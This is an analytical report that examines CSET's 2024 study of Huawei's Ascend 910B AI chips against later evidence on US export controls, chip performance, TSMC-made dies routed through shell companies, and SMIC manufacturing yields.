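# CSET's 2024 Report "Pushing the Limits" on Huawei's Ascend AI Chips, Compared with Later Production

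## What the CSET report asked and what it concluded

*Pushing the Limits: Huawei's AI Chip Tests U.S. Export Controls* is a short data analysis, or "data snapshot," of the Ascend 910B, an AI chip from the Chinese technology company Huawei. Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen, analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), published it on June 17, 2024 (Dohmen 2025, *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, footnote).

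By then, the United States had been restricting China's access to advanced AI chips for almost two years, and officials wanted to know whether the restrictions were working. Feldgoise and Dohmen treated China's progress in designing and making its own chips as one indicator of this. They asked how Huawei had produced the 910B inside China, what difficulties it had probably met and how it got around them.

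In *Pushing the Limits*, Feldgoise and Dohmen claimed that manufacturing problems were limiting Huawei's supply of Ascend chips and would probably continue to do so for a while. The report gives no unit figure for any year, so it is not an estimate of China's chip supply, though people sometimes describe it as one. Jeffrey Kessler, a US Commerce under secretary, did give Congress such an estimate in June 2025. He said Huawei would be able to make just 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025).

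### How an AI chip is made

The term "AI chip" has no fully agreed definition, as Dohmen told the Associated Press in remarks that CSET reprinted, but it generally covers computing hardware specialized for AI work. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), divides the process into three steps: design, fabrication and packaging.

Designers lay out the circuits with specialized software and send the resulting file to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The foundry builds the pattern layer by layer on a wafer, a silicon disc usually 300 mm across. It repeats the pattern over nearly the whole surface, so the finished wafer carries many identical rectangles called dies. MacroPolo's *Inside an AI Chip* compares the finished wafer to a book of stamps. AI dies are large. The main die of the first Ascend 910 measured 31.25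 by 14.6 mm, and Feldgoise and Dohmen calculated that 120 would fit on one wafer.

Not all 120 dies will work. The share that does is the yield, and it matters as much as the number of wafers. For illustration, a yield of 50 percent would give the foundry 60 good dies from that wafer, and 25 percent would give it 30, for the same machine time and nearly the same money. An AI chip can also be partly good, because much of the die consists of one block repeated many times, the AI core. If a few cores have defects, the maker can switch them off and sell the die as a slower model. The number of active cores in a product therefore gives outsiders a hint about how the manufacturing went. Much of the CSET argument depends on this hint, which is ambiguous because the designer may have chosen to put fewer cores on the die in the first place.

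In the last step, packaging, specialists cut the dies from the wafer and join each one to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough to keep the die from sitting idle. Most models of the 910B appear to have four stacks, and the weakest appears to have two. Some units fail at this stage, and others lose speed. Dohmen and Feldgoise had noted in an earlier CSET post on the 2023 export controls that a chip's performance often falls during testing and packaging. A shortage of any one of wafers, working dies, memory or packaging capacity is enough to limit the number of finished chips.

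Huawei designs its own chips through its subsidiary HiSilicon, and does it well. In late 2018, only Apple and Huawei sold phones with 7-nanometer (7 nm) processors, then the most advanced, according to *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Both companies designed their processors in-house and hired Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make them. Very few firms can run a 7 nm factory, and every such factory relies on American technology that the US government controls. Industry sources told CSIS that all of China's toolmakers together could supply less than a tenth of the types of advanced equipment a 7 nm factory needs. Huawei's dependence on outside factories therefore gave the US government a way to restrict its chip supply, even though the factories were not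 American.

### The export controls, 2019 to 2023

In 2019, Huawei released the Ascend 910, which TSMC made on a 7 nm process. Chinese server makers built the chip into their products, and data centers with ties to the Chinese government installed it.

In the same year, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security put Huawei on the Entity List, a register of foreign organizations to which exporting most controlled American goods requires a license. Feldgoise and Dohmen dated the listing to 2020, but the Bureau's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) gives the effective date as May 16, 2019. The error doesn't affect their argument, because the listing isn't what stopped the Ascend 910. It covered American goods going to Huawei, which generally excluded chips that TSMC made in Taiwan to Huawei's designs.

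A year later, in its May 2020 announcement *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List*, the U.S. Department of Commerce objected that Huawei was commissioning chips from overseas foundries that used American equipment. The department amended the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US controls to goods that foreigners make with US technology. A foundry using the specified American tools now needed a license to make a chip to Huawei's design if it knew the chip was bound for Huawei. Foundries that had already started on Huawei's orders got 120 days to ship them. TSMC has said that it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020, which fits that deadline, according to Fortune's *TSMC cuts off a customer that was secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024). In August 2020 the bureau widened the rule again so that Huawei could not instead buy chips that the same factories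 made to other companies' designs.

Huawei used its stockpile and turned to Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), the leading foundry in mainland China. SMIC was also added to the Entity List, in December 2020, but under less strict terms. The government would presumptively deny licenses only for items "uniquely required" to make chips of 10 nm and below, and as CSIS pointed out, nearly all the equipment used to make such chips is also used to make older ones. Commerce officials often approved the license applications. By July 2022 at the latest, SMIC was selling 7 nm chips for cryptocurrency mining, although it had no extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which make the process faster and more reliable. In August 2023, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro phone with a chip made using N+2, an improved version of SMIC's process.

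The US government had meanwhile extended its export controls from single companies to all of China. On October 7, 2022, the bureau announced in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) that sellers would need a license to send China the most powerful AI chips. The same package restricted the tools for making advanced chips, with a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned factories working at roughly 14 or 16 nm and below. Nvidia, the American market leader, then designed chips for China just under the limits. On October 17, 2023, the bureau closed that route by dropping the criterion Nvidia had designed around, the speed at which chips exchange data, and judging data-center chips by total performance and performance per unit of area. It also told foundries to investigate any customer whose design had more than 50 billion transistors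 and high-bandwidth memory.

These later rules both helped and hurt Huawei. They ended legal sales of Nvidia's A100 and its successors in China, which sent customers to the Ascend line, but they also made it harder for SMIC to add the capacity to serve those customers. Dohmen made both points in her testimony, adding that Chinese chipmakers had stocked up on foreign tools beforehand, so the equipment controls would hurt them only after a delay.

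The dates also show that Huawei developed the 910B to replace a chip it had lost to the 2020 rule, rather than in response to the first country-wide controls in October 2022. The 910B first appeared in technical documents that same month, so the design work must have begun well before those controls. Feldgoise and Dohmen thought it unlikely that Huawei marketed the 910B to outsiders before early 2023.

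### The evidence: documents about chips and servers

CSET was tracking more than 180 AI chips from over 30 Chinese organizations at the time. For this study, Feldgoise and Dohmen read the technical documentation for both generations of the Ascend 910 and for more than 20 server products built around them. They used a paper by the first generation's designers to fill in details of its architecture.

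Huawei's product names were confusing, and some of its published numbers were wrong. It sold a first-generation model as the "Ascend 910 B", with a space, and then called the whole second generation "Ascend 910B", without one. It listed the 910B3 with the same number of cores and the same clock speed as the slower 910B4, but with a higher maximum performance. Feldgoise and Dohmen found that a clock speed of 1.8 GHz instead of 1.65 GHz reproduced the published performance exactly, and they corrected the entry. They also compared successive versions of a document and found that the top model of a planned Ascend 910C had 50 cores in an early version but 24 in later ones, which they read as a possible sign of manufacturing problems.

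Papers like these give a chip's intended number of active cores, clock speed, memory and theoretical maximum performance. They are also good evidence of when a product existed as a plan. They don't show how many units left the factory, and plans can change, as the 910C's did. The version Huawei eventually sold in 2025 joins two 910B dies in one package.

Specification sheets and server manuals don't show which foundry made a particular die. Feldgoise and Dohmen wrote without qualification in the body of their text that the 910B came from China, SMIC's home country, but their footnote said the chip "is believed to be" a product of SMIC's N+2 process, citing outside reporting that included the *Financial Times*. Four months later, the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei accelerator and found a 910B die made by TSMC, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips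 Were Produced by TSMC* (2024).

### Six judgments that later evidence can test

Feldgoise and Dohmen reached these conclusions:

- The 910B improved on the 910 by less than Huawei advertised, with only three quarters of the claimed gain coming from better hardware.
- SMIC manufactured the 910B in mainland China on its 7 nm process.
- The fall in active cores, from 30–32 in the first generation to 20–25 in the second, pointed to poor yields at SMIC or to scarce capacity there.
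- Huawei needed at least two years to redesign the chip and have it made at home.
- Manufacturing constraints would likely keep limiting China's access to advanced AI chips, at least in the short term.
- Huawei was still innovating but was falling behind the American leaders.

"Pushing the Limits" states these conclusions with different degrees of confidence. The first is arithmetic on published specifications, which anyone can redo. The explanation for the missing cores is described as "likely", with two possible causes left open. The supply forecast is the least precise, because "short term" has no date attached. It does say that the limits would last until SMIC improved its yields and brought more capacity online, which gives readers two things to watch. The report attributes the limits to SMIC's 7 nm lines having to supply both Huawei's phones and its AI chips, so that making more of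 one left fewer wafers for the other.

The most confident claim in "Pushing the Limits", which is not in the list, is that US export controls had "almost certainly" slowed Huawei's progress. This is a plausible explanation for the two-year gap, but nobody can observe how Huawei would have done with continued access to TSMC, so later production figures are only indirect evidence.

Feldgoise and Dohmen also called both generations of Ascend chips consequential innovations and the 910B a true Chinese-made alternative to the A100. They noted that Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek had bought the 910B, and that it was the kind of chip the controls were meant to keep out of China.

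Journalists mostly covered the other half. TechRadar's *Huawei claims its AI chip is faster than Nvidia A100* contrasted the report with a Huawei executive's claim that the 910B beat the A100 by 20 percent in some tests, and said the report showed how the controls were "hindering Huawei's production". The article also wrongly credited the higher clock speed with a 50 percent boost. Feldgoise and Dohmen had attributed half of the increase to clock speed, which comes to about an eighth of the old chip's performance. CSET's press notices, *Huawei Readies New Chip to Challenge Nvidia, Surmounting U.S. Sanctions* (2024) and *TSMC Chips Ended Up in Devices Made by China's Huawei* (2024), list citations in a *Wall Street Journal* story about the 910C that August and a *New York Times* story about the TSMC discovery that October.

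In 2024, Dohmen and Feldgoise wrote in the report that SMIC's yields "appear to be low", without giving a percentage. In her testimony the following February, Dohmen cited the report for a stronger claim, that Chinese foundries made 7 nm chips at yields "far below industry standards".

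## How much faster the Ascend 910B was

The best Ascend 910B was rated at 400 TFLOPS, a quarter more than the 320 TFLOPS of the best Ascend 910. One TFLOPS is a trillion additions or multiplications per second, here on 16-bit numbers, a format called FP16. CSET concluded that part of the gain came from a change in how Huawei counted, and that the new chip was really about 1.2 times as fast. All these figures are theoretical maximums, which assume that every part of the chip is always busy.

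### The formula

Peak performance is the product of three numbers: the operations one AI core does in a clock cycle, the number of active cores, and the number of cycles per second. For the 910B, CSET used this equation:

TFLOPS = 8,704 × active cores × clock speed in GHz ÷ 1,000

The 910B3, one of the slower models, has 20 active cores and runs at 1.8 GHz. That gives 8,704 × 20 × 1.8 ÷ 1,000 = 313 TFLOPS, the figure Huawei published.

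CSET caught the wrong clock speed in Huawei's documents because the listed 1.65 GHz would give only 287 TFLOPS. The corrected 1.8 GHz is also the clock speed of the 910B2.

The calculated performance matches the published figure less closely for the 910B4. Huawei's documents give its clock speed as 1.5 GHz in some places and 1.65 GHz in others. These speeds imply 261 and 287 TFLOPS, while the published figure is 280. CSET considered the higher speed more likely. The resulting error of 7 TFLOPS is small for a whole chip, but it matters more when the amounts in question are 10 or 20 TFLOPS.

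| | Ascend 910 (2019) | Ascend 910B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Active AI cores | 30–32 | 20–25 |
| Units in each core | 1 matrix, 1 vector | 1 matrix, 2 vector |
| Highest peak performance (FP16) | 320 TFLOPS | 400 TFLOPS |
| Cache shared by all cores | 32 MB | 192 MB |
| Type of high-bandwidth memory | HBM2 | HBM2e |
| Maximum memory capacity | 32 GB | 64 GB |
| Maximum memory bandwidth | 1,228 GB/s | 1,600 GB/s |

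The table shows only the best chip of each generation. The 910B3 and 910B4 both have a lower peak than the best 910. The 400 TFLOPS figure is for a 25-core version of the top model, the 910B1, which Huawei appears to have later cut to 24 cores. CSET found no published performance figure for the 24-core version, but at the same clock speed it would reach 384 TFLOPS.

### Where the extra 80 TFLOPS came from

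Each AI core has a matrix unit, which multiplies grids of numbers and does most of the computation in a neural network, and one or more vector units, which handle the simpler steps in between. CSET attributed 40 of the 80 additional TFLOPS to a faster clock and 20 to a second vector unit in each core. The last 20 came from a change in what Huawei counted, since its published figure for the 910 covered only the matrix units and its figure for the 910B also included the vector units.

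CSET calculates that the old chip's peak would be 340 TFLOPS if counted the new way. The 910B's peak of 400 TFLOPS is then 60 TFLOPS higher instead of 80, or about 1.2 times the old chip's peak.

Adding the two kinds of unit together makes sense only if they can work at the same time, and the 910's designers wrote in a paper that they can. CSET suggested that Huawei might have left the vector units out of the first generation's figure because machine learning software could not use them directly until the second generation. For programmers, some of the "accounting change" was therefore a real gain. The step from 340 to 400 is the fairer comparison of the hardware, while 320 to 400 may be closer to what customers noticed.

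### Checking the split

The 40/20/20 split is harder to reproduce than the formula. The following calculation, which is not CSET's, assumes that a matrix unit does 8,192 operations per cycle in both generations. A unit that multiplies two 16-by-16 matrices every cycle would do 4,096 multiplications and 4,096 additions, which matches this figure. The 910B does 8,704 operations per core per cycle, so 512 are left for the two vector units, or 256 each.

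If the 910's vector unit was the same size, it did one thirty-second as many operations as the matrix unit. Counting it would add 10 TFLOPS to the original 320, whatever the number of cores, so the old chip's restated peak would be 330 rather than 340. Crediting each of the 910's cores with the full 8,704 operations would give 340, but that includes a second vector unit the 910 didn't have. It is unclear whether CSET did this, because the footnote with the formula doesn't show how the 8,704 operations are divided between the units. The mismatch is a reason to doubt the split, but it doesn't prove the split wrong.

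The faster clock also contributed more to performance than "40 TFLOPS" suggests. On the same assumption, a 910 with 32 cores needs a clock speed of about 1.22 GHz to reach 320 TFLOPS, and a 910B with 25 cores needs about 1.84 GHz, or about 50 percent more, to reach 400. At the old speed, losing seven cores would have cut the output of the matrix units from 320 to 250 TFLOPS. The 40 TFLOPS must therefore be the net gain after the faster clock made up for the missing cores. CSET wrote that the two generations do nearly the same work per cycle, apart from the extra vector unit and the accounting change. That is true of a single core, but the 910B as a whole does about a fifth less per cycle than the 910.

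This recalculation divides the 80 TFLOPS into roughly 58 from the clock (net of the lost cores), 12 from the second vector unit and 10 from the counting, so the hardware accounts for almost 90 percent of the advertised gain instead of 75 percent. Either way, the 910B was about 1.2 times as fast as the 910 (400 is 1.21 times 330 and 1.18 times 340). Huawei's figures overstated the gain, though perhaps by less than CSET thought.

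### What peak figures leave out

How much of the chip's peak performance a user gets depends largely on memory, which improved more than peak performance did in the 910B. Huawei made the shared cache six times as large and the caches inside each core smaller, doubling the on-chip memory overall. The external memory became 30 percent faster and could hold twice as much. The 910B4 is the exception, with 800 GB/s of bandwidth compared with the old chip's 1,228 GB/s.

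The second vector unit probably also adds more to actual speed than its small share of peak performance suggests. The first generation's designers had worried that the vector unit would slow the matrix unit, and CSET thought Huawei added a second vector unit because this had happened. The 910B may therefore have been more than 1.2 times as fast as the 910 in practice. The comparison uses no benchmark results, so it can't confirm this.

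Huawei's software puts its chips at a disadvantage against Nvidia's. Programs run on Ascend chips through CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA. The research group Epoch AI says CANN is years behind and gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia. Software can greatly change the speed of the same hardware. The same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens (pieces of text) per second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another.

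### The gap with Nvidia, 2020 to 2026

The first Ascend 910 was rated at 320 TFLOPS, close to the 312 of Nvidia's 2020 A100, though CSET noted that it fell short in practice. The 910B was rated at 400 TFLOPS, higher than the A100, but by then Nvidia had the H100, rated at 989.5 TFLOPS, about two and a half times as much as the 910B. Nvidia and its American rival AMD had each tripled their chips' performance in one generation, while Huawei's had increased by a factor of 1.2. This difference was the basis for the judgment that Huawei was "falling behind."

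Later comparisons point the same way, but they use different number formats and don't form a single series. McGuire, of the US think tank the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), calculated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025) that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best. He expected the ratio to reach 17 by the second half of 2027. He measured power by total processing performance (TPP), which US export rules use. TPP is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits, so it doesn't rise when a chip works twice as fast on numbers half as long.

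In 2026 Epoch AI compared the chips' speeds in number formats with fewer bits, which developers increasingly use because they save time and memory. In the 4-bit format FP4, Nvidia's B300 peaks at 13.5 PFLOPS (thousands of TFLOPS) and Huawei's Ascend 950 peaks at 2. In the 8-bit format FP8, the Ascend 950DT peaks at 1 PFLOPS, about half the speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

| Huawei chip | Nvidia chip | Measure | Nvidia's performance as a multiple of Huawei's | Source |
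|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910 | A100 | FP16 | 1.0 | CSET |
| Ascend 910B | A100 | FP16 | 0.8 | CSET |
| Ascend 910B | H100 | FP16 | 2.5 | CSET |
| Best of 2025 | Best of 2025 | TPP | about 5 | McGuire |
| Ascend 950DT | H100 | FP8 | about 2 | Epoch AI |
| Ascend 950 | B300 | FP4 | 6.75 | Epoch AI |

McGuire also pointed out that both versions of the Ascend 950 have a lower TPP than their predecessor, the 910C. Smaller dies probably explain much of the drop. But the 950 runs FP8 and FP4 natively and the 910C doesn't, so customers who use those formats lose less performance than the drop in TPP would imply, and may even gain some. Memory is a clearer sign of trouble. The 950PR, which Huawei released first, has a bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s, no more than the 910B had in 2022. Epoch AI thinks Huawei gave it a cheaper kind of memory because HBM was so scarce. Huawei sells the chip for processing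 prompts, where bandwidth matters less.

The gap is narrower per dollar. Assuming prices of about $40,000 for the B300 and $20,000 for the 950DT, Epoch AI put Nvidia's advantage at 3.4 times in FP4 and found no advantage in memory bandwidth. In September 2026, though, The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported that Huawei had raised the 950DT's price by 60 percent. If $20,000 was the correct price before the increase, Nvidia now leads in memory bandwidth per dollar too.

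### Huawei's accelerated roadmap

Huawei announced a three-year AI chip plan in September 2025. According to China Economic Review's *Huawei unveils three-year AI chip roadmap*, rotating chairman Xu Zhijun promised to double performance nearly every year. The 950PR was due in the first quarter of 2026, the 950DT late that year, the 960 in late 2027 and the 970 in late 2028. Huawei (2026) presented the same schedule on a slide in April 2026.

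On September 17, 2026, Huawei moved up the release of its 960 chips. Cooter (2026) reported in *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster* that the 960DT is now due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early. The 960PR is to follow in the third quarter, one quarter early. 董 (2026) observed in *华为全联接大会* that the original roadmap had a single date for the whole 960 series, so the "nine months early" in the headlines applies only to the 960DT. Huawei's large systems built around the 960 are not due until the third and fourth quarters of 2027. The company plans to release the 970 in 2028 and a new chip, the 980, in 2029.

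Huawei said the 960 doubled performance, and its system figures roughly support this. *2026华为全联接大会* (杨, 2026), published on the Chinese news site DoNews, gave the new system's maximum as 4,096 chips and 8 million TFLOPS in FP8. That is about 1.95 PFLOPS per chip, twice the 950DT's figure and almost equal to the H100's 1.98. If Huawei keeps to its dates, it will match the H100's peak in early 2027, more than four years after Nvidia began shipping that chip.

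The new schedule weakens McGuire's and Epoch AI's forecasts for 2027, which assumed that the Ascend 960 would arrive at the end of that year. Epoch AI's expected 17.5-fold gap in FP4 performance corresponds to an Nvidia chip with 35 PFLOPS against the Ascend 950's 2. If the 960 has twice the 950's performance, the gap would be about ninefold. That is still wider than the 6.75-fold gap of 2026, so Huawei would keep falling behind, but more slowly than forecast.

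Huawei argues that single chips are the wrong thing to compare. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend chips so tightly that they can work almost as one machine, while the equivalent Nvidia rack has 72. *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* (杨, 2026) describes a Huawei simulation in which grouping 100,000 chips into units of about 4,000 instead of 8 raised the share of peak performance used in training 2.75-fold. A Morgan Stanley analyst quoted by The Straits Times also saw the "effective gap" narrowing for such reasons. Epoch AI agreed that Huawei competes best with large systems, but noted that its largest ones can't connect all their chips at full speed and that Huawei doesn't publish the measurements needed to judge them.

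Chinese developers' use of the chips is perhaps better evidence than either side's calculations. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data center in Inner Mongolia to run its models. But The Straits Times reported that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese labs still rely largely on Nvidia for training.

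## Who made the Ascend 910B and why it had fewer cores

The best Ascend 910 had 32 active AI cores, while no 910B has more than 25. CSET took the drop as a sign of problems at SMIC, which it believed had made the 910B. Photographs of the die have since contradicted both explanations CSET offered, and teardowns have shown that TSMC made at least some of the dies.

### CSET's two explanations

The core design had changed little between generations, so CSET looked to manufacturing for an explanation. One possibility was that Huawei had kept a die of similar size with 32 cores, but SMIC's yields were so low that only 20 to 25 cores could be enabled. The other was that Huawei had designed a smaller die with fewer cores, to get more dies from each of SMIC's scarce 7 nm wafers.

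An endnote contains a calculation for the second possibility. The 910's main die has an area of 456 mm², and 120 fit on a wafer if the dies are 0.1 mm apart and the outer 3 mm of the wafer stays empty. Removing six cores of 5.7 mm² each would shrink the die to 422 mm², and 131 would fit, a gain of 9 percent. CSET warned that the real calculation was more complicated because Huawei had also made the shared cache six times as large, so leaving out cores might only have made room for the cache.

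In late 2024, someone posting as Kurnalsalts published photographs of the original Ascend 910 and 910B dies. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*, the 910B die measures 21.32 by 31.22 mm, or 666 mm², and appears to have 25 cores. It is nearly 50% larger than the original 910 die. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* estimates that roughly 80 of the 910B dies fit on a wafer.

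Neither explanation holds as CSET stated it. The die never had 32 cores, and it grew rather than shrank, so each wafer yields a third fewer dies, not 9 percent more. The remark about the cache fits the photographs better. Seven more cores of the old size would have added about 40 mm² and taken the die past 700 mm². Epoch AI puts the limit for a single die at about 850 mm², so Huawei could probably have kept all 32 cores, but the even larger die would have been harder to make.

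Tom's Hardware suggested that the die's size could also be because SMIC's process packs transistors less densely than TSMC's. This explanation applies only if SMIC made the photographed die, which the article presents as a belief rather than a finding.

The differences between the 910B models are consistent with switching off bad cores. A 25-core die with up to five bad cores can still become a 910B3 or 910B4, which have 20. This may also explain why Huawei apparently cut the top model from 25 cores to 24, since a 24-core product can use a die with one bad core.

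### The TSMC die

For the teardown that Bloomberg reported in October 2024, TechInsights bought a Huawei accelerator card, the Atlas 300T A2, and ground down its processor to examine the structures inside, according to heise online's *Surprise*. The firm had earlier examined the Kirin 9000S phone processor and identified SMIC as its maker, so it had experience in telling the two foundries apart.

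heise online saw three possible explanations. Huawei might have been using dies it had stored since 2020, TSMC might still have been supplying it directly or through a third party, or SMIC might have copied TSMC's process more exactly than anyone thought. Old stock was not a far-fetched idea. In late 2023, Huawei had released a laptop with a processor that TSMC made in 2020.

TSMC denied supplying Huawei after the 2020 cutoff and said it had contacted the US Commerce Department about the matter. Huawei said it had made no chips through TSMC since the 2020 rule took effect and had "never launched the 910B chip," Bloomberg reported. Huawei had held no launch event for the chip, but iFlytek had shown a server containing it in August 2023, and Baidu had ordered more than 1,000 of the chips that year.

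The evidence soon pointed to a third party. Fortune reported that, according to Taiwan's economic ministry, TSMC had stopped shipping to a client on October 11, and the company had been a client since before the 2020 deadline. Two people told Reuters that the client was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency-mining equipment. Sophgo had ordered chips that matched the one in the 910B, according to the Reuters story, which Prothom Alo published as *TSMC suspended shipments to China firm after chip found on Huawei processor*. Sophgo denied ever doing business with Huawei and said it had sent TSMC a detailed report to prove it.

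Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* said it was impossible for a customer to order a Huawei design this complex without TSMC noticing. heise online thought this could happen only if the 910B was so different from the 910 that TSMC would not recognize it. The photographs suggest that it was that different, with a different shape, a different number of cores and a much larger area.

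### The Foundry Rule

The US government responded in January 2025 with a regulation known as the Foundry Rule. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security conceded that the existing warning signs had not been enough. The 2023 threshold of 50 billion transistors missed chips that had fewer but could still exceed the performance limits. A customer could order a die just under the threshold and have another company package it into something more powerful. Contracts sometimes barred the foundry from studying the design file, and even with the file, the foundry would struggle to work out a chip's performance.

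The new rule reverses the burden of proof. It presumes that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip, which needs a license, unless the exporter can show otherwise in one of three ways:

- The designer is one that the US government has approved, or one that meets set criteria. It must have its headquarters in Taiwan or a listed partner country, for example, and no parent company in China.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other listed countries, and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* notes that the ceiling rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029 for chips without high-bandwidth memory.
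- An approved packaging company confirms the transistor count.

These tests rely on things a foundry or packager can check rather than the customer's performance claims. The bureau also added Sophgo and 15 other companies to the Entity List. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) quotes the official reasons, which include "a risk of diversion to Huawei."

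CSIS expected the rule to close the shell-company route but thought an approved designer might still order chips on Huawei's behalf for the money.

### Which die TSMC made

CSIS reported in early 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million 910B dies for Huawei's shell companies. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* disputed this, arguing that the dies were for the original Ascend 910 and that SMIC made both the 910B and the 910C. The article credited TechInsights with this finding.

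TechInsights describes its work differently. In August 2025, it announced that it had finished its first analyses of the 910C and mentioned that it had analyzed the 910B's package and die the year before (TechInsights, 2025). It sells a separate study of the first-generation chip, *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis*. That chip came from an Atlas 300T card, without the "A2" in the name. Because TechInsights has studied both chips, it is unlikely to have confused them.

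The 910C teardown weakened the objection further. It found TSMC dies and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C*. TSMC replied that the die was the same one TechInsights had analyzed in October 2024, and that it had since stopped producing and selling it. So the 910B and 910C used the same TSMC die. Epoch AI puts the 910C's two logic dies at about 665 mm² each, which matches the photographed 910B die, not the original 910's 456 mm² die.

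The research firm SemiAnalysis made the broadest claim about TSMC's role, months before the 910C results. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, published on April 16, 2025, Patel, Nishball and Xie wrote that the US government, TechInsights and others had acquired 910Bs and 910Cs and that "every single one used TSMC dies." They estimated that Huawei had bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers through Sophgo.

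They did not say how many chips these buyers examined, or when Huawei made them. A few samples can't show that SMIC made none. But if half the chips on the market had SMIC dies, the chance that five independently purchased chips would all have TSMC dies is only about 3 percent. Several cards from one shipment would be much weaker evidence.

### What this does to CSET's account

CSET's statement that the 910B was made in mainland China was at best incomplete. McGuire suggested that TSMC may have made the vast majority of 910B and 910C dies, or even all of them. That probably goes too far, since industry sources gave CSIS a yield for 910B production at SMIC, which implies that SMIC made some. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a later SemiAnalysis article, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) described SMIC as struggling to get started while Huawei relied on TSMC dies through 2024 and 2025.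 Most likely, both foundries made the chip and TSMC made most of the early supply.

The claim that Huawei needed at least two years to redesign the chip and make it in China is also weaker than it looked. CSET measured from the 2020 rule to the 910B's first appearance in technical documents, but that appearance doesn't show that SMIC was already producing the chip. If SMIC began volume production later, "at least two years" is still true but understates the delay. The starting point is also uncertain, because Bloomberg noted that Huawei might have designed the 910B before it lost access to TSMC. McGuire dates the TSMC dies to 2023 and 2024, so they don't show who made the first samples.

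The discovery of TSMC-made dies most weakens CSET's inference from core counts to yields, because inactive cores on those dies are not evidence about SMIC's factory. But it strengthens CSET's wider point that supply was limited. A company that could get enough good dies in China would have had little reason to order them secretly from Taiwan, and Bloomberg took the discovery as a sign that China was still struggling to make enough advanced chips.

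### The conflicting reports of SMIC's yield

Journalists and analysts soon published figures for the low yields that CSET suspected. In mid-2024, the Korean business daily Chosun Biz reported a 20 percent yield for the 910B. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* found that translations of the Korean disagreed about whether the other 80 percent were useless or only had defects and could still be sold as slower models.

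In November 2024, Reuters reported a yield of 20 percent for the 910C, which Trivium China's *Huawei plans to push Ascend 910C into mass production in 2025* (2024) compared with a reported 50 percent for the 910B. In February 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that the 910C's yield was nearly 40 percent, enough to make the Ascend line profitable for the first time, according to Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*. Huawei was aiming for 60 percent. CSIS then rejected the *Financial Times* figure, citing industry sources that the yield was still 20 percent.

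| Date | Chip | Yield | Reported by | What counted as working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | 910B | 20% | Chosun Biz | Unclear |
| November 2024 | 910B | 50% | Trivium China | Not stated |
| November 2024 | 910C | 20% | Reuters | Not stated |
| February 2025 | 910C | nearly 40% | *Financial Times* | Not stated |
| Early 2025 | 910B | 20% | CSIS | Dies with full performance |

The two figures from November 2024 can't both be yields of the same die, and the 910C uses the 910B's die, so one of them may describe the finished product. If half of all dies work, two dies picked at random both work a quarter of the time. CSIS reports that about 75 percent of 910Cs survive packaging, which would reduce the total yield to about 19 percent. The match with the other November figure may be a coincidence, since manufacturers normally test dies before packaging them.

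CSIS suggested that the *Financial Times* had also counted partly working dies. A third possibility is that the 910C figures included some chips made with TSMC dies, in which case the figures would be weaker evidence about SMIC.

A simple formula helps to compare these numbers. If defects fall at random across the wafer, the share of dies with none is

yield = e^(−area × defect density)

For a 910B die of 6.66 cm² and a yield of 20 percent, the defect density is ln 5 ÷ 6.66, or about 0.24 per cm². At that density, a 4 cm² die would have a yield of about 38 percent, so the same factory can have very different yields on different products.

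Phone chips offer a rough check. CSIS put SMIC's yield on Huawei's phone processors at 50 to 70 percent. One of them, the Kirin 9020, has an area of 137 mm² according to Epoch AI. At 0.24 defects per cm², the density that matches 20 percent of 910B dies being free of defects, its yield would be 72 percent, just above that range. If 40 or 50 percent of 910B dies were free of defects, the phone chip's yield should be 83 or 87 percent. The top of the phone range therefore favors the 20 percent figure, but a phone yield of 50 percent would imply just 3 percent for the 910B. The 20 percent figure and the phone range also both come from CSIS, so they aren't independent.

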